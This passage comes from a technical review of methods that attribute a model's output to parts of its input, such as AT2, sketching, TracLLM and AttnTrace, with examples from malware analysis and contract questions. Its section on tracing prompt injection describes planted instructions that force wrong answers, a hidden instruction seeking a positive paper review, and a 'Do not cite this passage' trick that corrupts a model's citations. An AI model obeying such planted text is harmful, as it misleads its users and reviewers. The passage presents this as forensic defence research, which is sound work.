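Analysts with access to the model's internals can avoid most of the runs. A language model's attention weights determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Each layer has many attention heads with their own weights, and the average across heads is a poor guide to which positions matter. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, average attention was strongly correlated across models (median $r^2$ of 0.904), yet one model's average attention explained almost none of the variation in another's removal effects (0.002).

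Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that some heads are informative and others aren't. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient and scores a part $s$ of the text by

$$w(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to $s$, averaged over the response. Training adjusts the coefficients $\theta$ until the total score of the parts that a random mask keeps correlates as closely as possible with the logit of the response. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients to learn, however long the text is. ContextCite, by contrast, has to learn a new weight for every sentence of every document.

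Training used 2,000 examples with 32 masks each, or about 64,000 runs. After that, explaining a response took less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite reaches the same total after 2,000 explanations with 32 masks each, or after 250 explanations with 256 masks each.

AT2's scores were about as good as those of surrogates fitted to each example with many masks, both on the deletion test for the top five parts and on LDS. AT2 also did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 can score the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this use on a 7-billion-parameter model.

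AT2 learns to imitate a linear surrogate, so it has the same limits and still has trouble with repeated facts and combinations. The trained coefficients are also specific to one model, so an auditor can't reuse them for a closed model.

### Estimating every single removal at once

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all leave-one-out effects together, with a proof of accuracy. They replace the on-off mask with a dial for each position. A setting of $w_i=0$ keeps position $i$, $w_i=1$ removes it, and values in between reduce the attention it receives. Near the full text, the output $\varphi$ has the expansion

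$$\varphi(w)=\varphi(0)+\sum_i g_i w_i+\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}w_iw_j+\dots$$

Removing only position $i$ changes the output by $g_i+T_{ii}$ plus higher-order terms that also involve only $i$. One backward pass gives all the $g_i$. The method also needs the diagonal entries $T_{ii}$, but not the other $T_{ij}$, which would take far too much computation to calculate.

To estimate them, the algorithm draws a random complex number $r_j$ for each position and calculates $\sum_j T_{ij}r_j$ for all $i$ in a single pass. Multiplying the $i$-th result by the complex conjugate of $r_i$ gives $T_{ii}$ on average, because the terms with $j\neq i$ have random signs and directions and cancel out. The algorithm repeats this with new random numbers, treats the higher terms similarly, and then uses some calls to remove the positions with the largest estimated errors directly. For a fixed probability of success,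 the number of calls is at most of the order

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the permitted error. Beyond a certain length, the count no longer depends on $n$.

The guarantee requires stability. If $T^{(r)}$ collects the coefficients of all terms that multiply $r$ dial settings, the square root of the sum of their squares must satisfy

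$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert_F\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^{r}}\quad\text{for every }B>0,$$

and $\alpha(B)$ must not grow with the length of the text. This is a milder relative of the assumption that few positions matter. Many positions may have an effect, but the sum of their squared effects has to stay bounded, so only a limited number can have a large one.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in general if it can only query the model for outputs, gradients and directional derivatives. The limit also applies to outside auditors, who see only outputs.

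The constants in the proof are large, giving about 92,000 calls for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a 95% chance of success. Removing each word of a 6,000-word contract in turn takes far fewer calls, so the algorithm would simply do that. For an app of 520,000 instructions, it would make between five and six times fewer calls than removing each instruction in turn, but each call would take more computation. Proofs often overstate the number of calls needed in practice, but only experiments can show by how much.

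Liaw and colleagues have so far tested the method on only one short prompt, in which they gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short news items, one of which stated what colour a new coating turns when heated. They first used the gradient to identify the item with the answer and directly measured the effect of removing it. The random estimates, eight per trial over 128 trials, therefore covered only the eleven irrelevant items. These estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method with the same number of calls, and the size of the coefficients fell over the four orders measured. The independence from length relies on $\alpha(B)$ staying bounded as texts get longer, which a single short prompt can't show. The researchers call the test a proof of concept and note that removing each of the twelve items in turn may be faster.

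Even a perfect estimate would miss repeated evidence, as leave-one-out effects always do. If either of two clauses is enough for the answer, the output is $\varphi(w)=1-w_1w_2$, and both gradients and both diagonal entries are zero. The dependence on the pair is in $T_{12}$, which the algorithm averages away as noise.

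## How analysts use these explanations to find the decisive input

Whichever method produced the scores, the analyst starts with an alert, a long listing and a ranked list, and has time to look at perhaps ten items. The ranked list shows where to look first, but the analyst still has to establish which passage led to the decision and whether that passage is enough by itself. The model may also have relied on an artefact, a pattern in its training data unrelated to the threat or the question at hand.

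### What practitioners expect from highlighted features

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) held hour-long online interviews with 18 people who use, manage, build or study tools that classify security events. Seven were managers and only two had the job title of security analyst, although the paper's supplement lists eight who did reverse engineering. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help. Fifteen thought highlighted features would help, but only three had come across them in a real tool.

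The interviewers used an example explanation that was easy to like, namely that a file was malicious because it sent requests to a known command-and-control server, a machine from which attackers direct infected computers. An explanation like LEMNA's 2,048 highlighted instructions gives no such readable reason, so the participants' approval doesn't apply to it.

Ten participants wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the attack. Highlighted features help the first group more. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's check-engine light, which shows that something is wrong but not what. An analyst who learns that a certain instruction raised the score still doesn't know what the attacker did or which machine to disconnect.

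Participants also worried that explanations would overload them or, if wrong, persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Another manager said he knew nobody who reacts to an alert without investigating first. If so, the value of an explanation is the time it saves in that investigation. Interviews can't measure that time, and nobody in the study worked through the same kind of alert with and without an explanation.

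### How readers misread coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) ran controlled tests with laypeople and short sentences in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. In the first test, 50 crowdworkers saw 150 sentences from online reviews with the words shaded in red. They rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shades were random, so any pattern in the ratings that the shading didn't explain came from the readers.

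Darker shading had by far the largest effect on readers' ratings, as it should. But readers also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what ought to matter. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. This habit is dangerous for an analyst looking for artefacts, which are often things that no sensible reader would expect to matter.

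A second study with 25 German speakers and a third with 60 people and real integrated-gradient scores confirmed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) extended the work to 150 Wikipedia sentences and found that the words next to a highlighted word also change how people read it.

Bar charts removed the effect of word length on raters' judgments. They would be an easy improvement for security listings, where a two-letter opcode may appear next to a twenty-letter library function name. All the raters were laypeople, so trained analysts may not make the same mistakes.

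None of these studies is a controlled test on long sequences. The review sentences in the first study had at most 11 tokens. The results therefore don't show whether a list of ten passages helps a lawyer find the decisive clause in 6,000 words, or how many highlighted items a reader can take in before giving up.

### Functions instead of instructions

Malware analysts think in terms of functions, such as one that reads text messages or one that sends them to a server, and a high score on a single opcode is hard to relate to such behaviour. *FINER explain* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) is the code release for FINER, a framework that scores intelligible components, which are units that an expert in the task can interpret. For a classifier that reads opcodes, these components are functions. One of the released experiments uses the Android malware network DAMD.

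FINER combines several scoring methods, using a faithfulness measure adapted to components to decide how to combine them. It also fine-tunes the classifier on extra malicious samples, which it creates with guidance from the explanations. The resulting explanation describes the fine-tuned classifier. This is fine for a developer who then deploys that version, but an outside auditor can't fine-tune someone else's scanner.

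Analysts can turn instruction scores into function scores by summing or averaging them, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose each instruction in a 500-instruction function scores 0.01, while a ten-instruction function has one instruction that scores 0.9 and nine that score zero. The long function ranks first by sum (5 to 0.9), but the short one ranks first by average (0.09 to 0.01). An analyst can avoid the choice by overwriting each function with no-ops in turn and rerunning the classifier, which takes one run per function.

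Even a good ranking of functions can be too long to read. *Guided Malware Sample Analysis Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) presents MalwareExpert, which ranks functions and compares the top ones with malware reports written by experts. In the best case, the top 2% of functions covered, in three steps, all those the experts had annotated. In an app of 520,000 instructions with about 50 per function, the top 2% would be roughly 200 functions. Agreement with experts is evidence that a ranking is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

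### An artefact in a model of binary code

In *Which Instructions Matter the Most*, Dannehl, Valenzuela and Kinder (2025) used masking to look for patterns in a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. They studied CLAP and jTrans, two models that convert a function's machine code into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for functions compiled from the same source code. Reverse engineers use such models to recognise known functions in an unknown program.

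For each instruction, Dannehl and colleagues replaced all its tokens with the mask token and calculated the cosine similarity between the original embedding and the new one. A lower similarity means the instruction is more important. They masked instructions rather than deleting them because deleting a call can leave code that prepares arguments for a function it never calls. Both models had also learned to predict masked tokens during training.

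One example function has seven instructions, including a call to `free`, which releases memory. Masking the call lowered the similarity to 0.498. Masking the next most important instruction, which sets a stored value to zero, lowered it only to 0.932.

Raw similarities can't be compared between functions, because masking one instruction changes a long function's embedding less than a short one's. Instructions with more tokens also have a larger effect because the mask covers more. Dannehl and colleagues therefore ranked the instructions within each function and compared only those with the same number of tokens. After this correction, calls were more important than average in both models. In CLAP, calls to functions with a known name mattered most. Untrained versions of the models distinguished much less between instructions, so the preference came from training.

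A preference for calls makes sense, since what a function does depends heavily on what it calls. The result for `endbr64` is more worrying, because this instruction does nothing except mark a permitted target for an indirect jump, and compilers emit it only under certain settings. In jTrans it was 0.5 standard deviations more important than the average instruction of its length, while in the untrained model it was 0.2 less important. Earlier researchers had found that removing `endbr64` made jTrans considerably more accurate, so the model had apparently learned to rely on a compiler setting.

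CLAP mostly ignored `endbr64`, except in 629 cases where the disassembler, the program that turns machine code into readable instructions, had attached a comment giving an alternative name for the function. CLAP read the comment as part of the instruction, and masking that instruction then had a very large effect. An analyst who saw only the high score might conclude that CLAP shared jTrans's fault, when the useful information was in the disassembler's comment.

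An analyst can take these averages as a warning about a model, but they don't show what decided an individual match. Masking an instruction may shift the embedding without changing which known function is closest. To find out whether `endbr64` decided a particular match, the analyst can remove it, run the model again and repeat the search. Dannehl and colleagues gave no special treatment to instructions that occur several times in a function, so they may have underestimated the importance of repeated ones.

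### Finding planted text after an incident

Language models that read documents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the model follows it. Once someone notices the bad output, an investigator has to find the hidden instruction. Prompt injection is well suited to testing explanations with planted evidence, because the wrong answer shows that the model followed the hidden instruction.

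*TracLLM* describes a search that splits a document into 100-word passages and divides these into eight groups. It scores each group, keeps the best five, splits each of those in half and scores again, until five single passages remain. It does this with three scoring methods: running the model on a group alone, removing the group, and adding groups in random order. A passage's final score is the highest of the three.

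In the random-order method, TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a group's effects. This helps when passages act jointly, because a full average would dilute their effects. However, the result is no longer a Shapley value, so analysts can't read the scores as shares of the output.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a faster alternative to TracLLM from the same group, scores each passage by the attention it receives from the response. It averages that attention over only the five tokens that receive the most, since most tokens carry little information. The paper also found that attention is split among copies of an instruction. AttnTrace therefore scores a random 40% of the passages and repeats this 30 times, so that fewer copies are present at once and each receives more attention.

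The experimenters ran the same test on both methods, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model and documents that averaged 11,214 words. They planted an instruction at five random places in each document, telling the model to give a certain wrong answer. Each method had to select five passages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
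| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |

Leave-one-out failed because removing one copy of the instruction left four others in place. Recall looks lower than it should because an instruction that crosses a passage boundary counts as two malicious passages. Precision and recall together imply about six malicious passages per document, so a list of five can't have a recall much above 0.82, and AttnTrace came close to that limit.

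Running the model once on each passage by itself (the "Each passage alone" row) was as accurate as TracLLM and took about a hundredth of the time. It worked because each planted instruction was enough by itself to produce the wrong answer. The experimenters then split the attack between two texts, one stating Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output it. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, recall was 0.14 for the single-passage method and 0.95 for TracLLM. Wang and colleagues repeated the split attack with AttnTrace. In their runs, AttnTrace and TracLLM both had a recall of 0.98, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389.

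The comparison omits a method that takes even less compute. The planted instruction contains the wrong answer word for word, so an investigator could search the document for that answer without running any model. The comparison doesn't show how often such a search would also turn up innocent passages. Asking the model to name its sources also takes little compute, but an attacker can interfere. When GPT-4o cited passages planted to spread false facts, its precision on one dataset was 0.88, but this fell to 0.50 once each planted text also contained the words "Do not cite this passage."

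AttnTrace needs attention weights, which aren't available for closed models. Wang and colleagues therefore used Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers written by GPT-5 and other closed models, then tested the result on the model that wrote each answer. With three planted instructions, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 60% of cases. After they removed the five passages that AttnTrace had picked, the rate fell to 0%. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 82% to 1%.

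This is strong evidence that an open model can be used to find commands planted in a closed model's input. It is weaker evidence for ordinary contract questions, where models agree less on which sentences matter. An instruction to output a given answer is written to influence any model that reads it, but a model has to pick out a governing-law clause from many sentences in the same legal style.

Wang and colleagues also tried AttnTrace on a real research paper with a hidden instruction to give a positive review. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the 18,350-word paper and strongly recommended acceptance. In 36.2 seconds, AttnTrace ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first among about 184 passages. However, language models may praise a paper without being told to. Removing the passage and asking for another review would test whether the instruction was responsible, but Wang and colleagues don't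 report doing this in the case study.

DataSentinel, a program that detects injected instructions, classified every clean long document as malicious. When it read only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it then missed up to 21% of attacks. Reading only the top passages might also help human investigators, but the detector was easy to improve on because it had flagged every long text.

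### Checking one answer on a contract

Suppose a model is asked which law governs a 6,000-word contract and answers "Illinois." An analyst scores the contract's 300 sentences by running the model 32 times, keeping a random half of the sentences each time. The governing-law clause gets the highest score. A real contract would require the same checks and the same number of calls.

The analyst first repeats the scoring with new masks. Two lists of ten sentences drawn at random from 300 would have an average of 0.33 sentences in common. Here the clause ranks first in both lists, but almost all the other sentences differ, so the analyst can set most of those aside. The line "Governing law: Illinois", from the summary on the last page, appears in only one list. With so few masks, a sentence that matters can drop out by chance, so the comparison is better for confirming that a sentence matters than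 for ruling it out.

Next, the analyst removes the clause and asks again. The model still answers "Illinois". Either the clause doesn't matter or something else in the contract leads to the same answer. If the answer had changed, the analyst would remove another sentence of similar length to check whether any deletion of that size changes the answer.

A text search for "Illinois" finds the summary line and a postal address in Chicago. The analyst removes the clause and the summary line together, and the model now replies that the contract names no governing law, so the two are redundant. A text search misses copies in different words, such as "the law of the state where the Seller has its head office". To find these, the analyst can leave the clause out and score the remaining text again. *TracLLM* repeats this step, removing the top five passages each round until the output changes. With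 ten planted instructions in each document, it stopped after 2.11 rounds on average, and the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 1%.

The analyst then gives the model only the clause and the question, and the model answers "Illinois". The analyst must also ask the question without the contract, because a model that answers "Illinois" anyway would pass the first check without using the clause. If the clause alone had not been enough, the analyst would look for other text the model needed, such as a definition elsewhere in the contract, and add it back.

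The model might still be treating any mention of governing law as a cue to name a state, and taking the state itself from the Chicago address. Removing the clause would change the answer in that case too. To test this, the analyst changes "Illinois" to "Ohio" in both the clause and the summary line, and the model answers "Ohio". When the analyst changes only the address to one in Ohio, the model still answers "Illinois". Together, these results show that the model takes the state from the clause or the summary line. The edited contracts also read normally, so the objection that perturbed inputs are unlike the training data hardly applies.

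| Step | Error that it catches | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the scoring | The sentence ranks high only because of the masks drawn | 32 |
| Remove the clause | The answer doesn't need the clause | 1 |
| Search for a copy and remove both | A copy hides the effect of the clause | 1, plus 32 if the text search fails |
| Keep only the clause, then no contract | The clause needs a partner, or the model is guessing | 2 |
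| Edit the clause and its copy, then the address | The clause is only a cue and the answer comes from elsewhere | 2 |

With the first scoring run, this comes to 70 calls. The two scoring runs send about 192,000 words to the model, and the six individual checks send about 24,000. An analyst on a small budget can start with the individual checks and repeat the scoring only if removing the clause and its copies changes nothing. Each check is less certain if the service varies its answers, but running each one five times would take 30 calls, still fewer than one scoring run.

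If an analyst edited only the clause and left "Illinois" in the summary, the contract would contradict itself. The model's answer would then show whether it follows the clause or the summary when they conflict, but not which one it used when they agreed.

Some of these steps work less well on programs. An analyst can overwrite a suspicious function with no-ops and check the label, but keeping only that function means overwriting most of the app. The analyst learns more by replacing one suspicious call with a harmless one of the same length, or adding a suspected artefact such as `endbr64` to a function that lacks it, and seeing whether the model's output changes.
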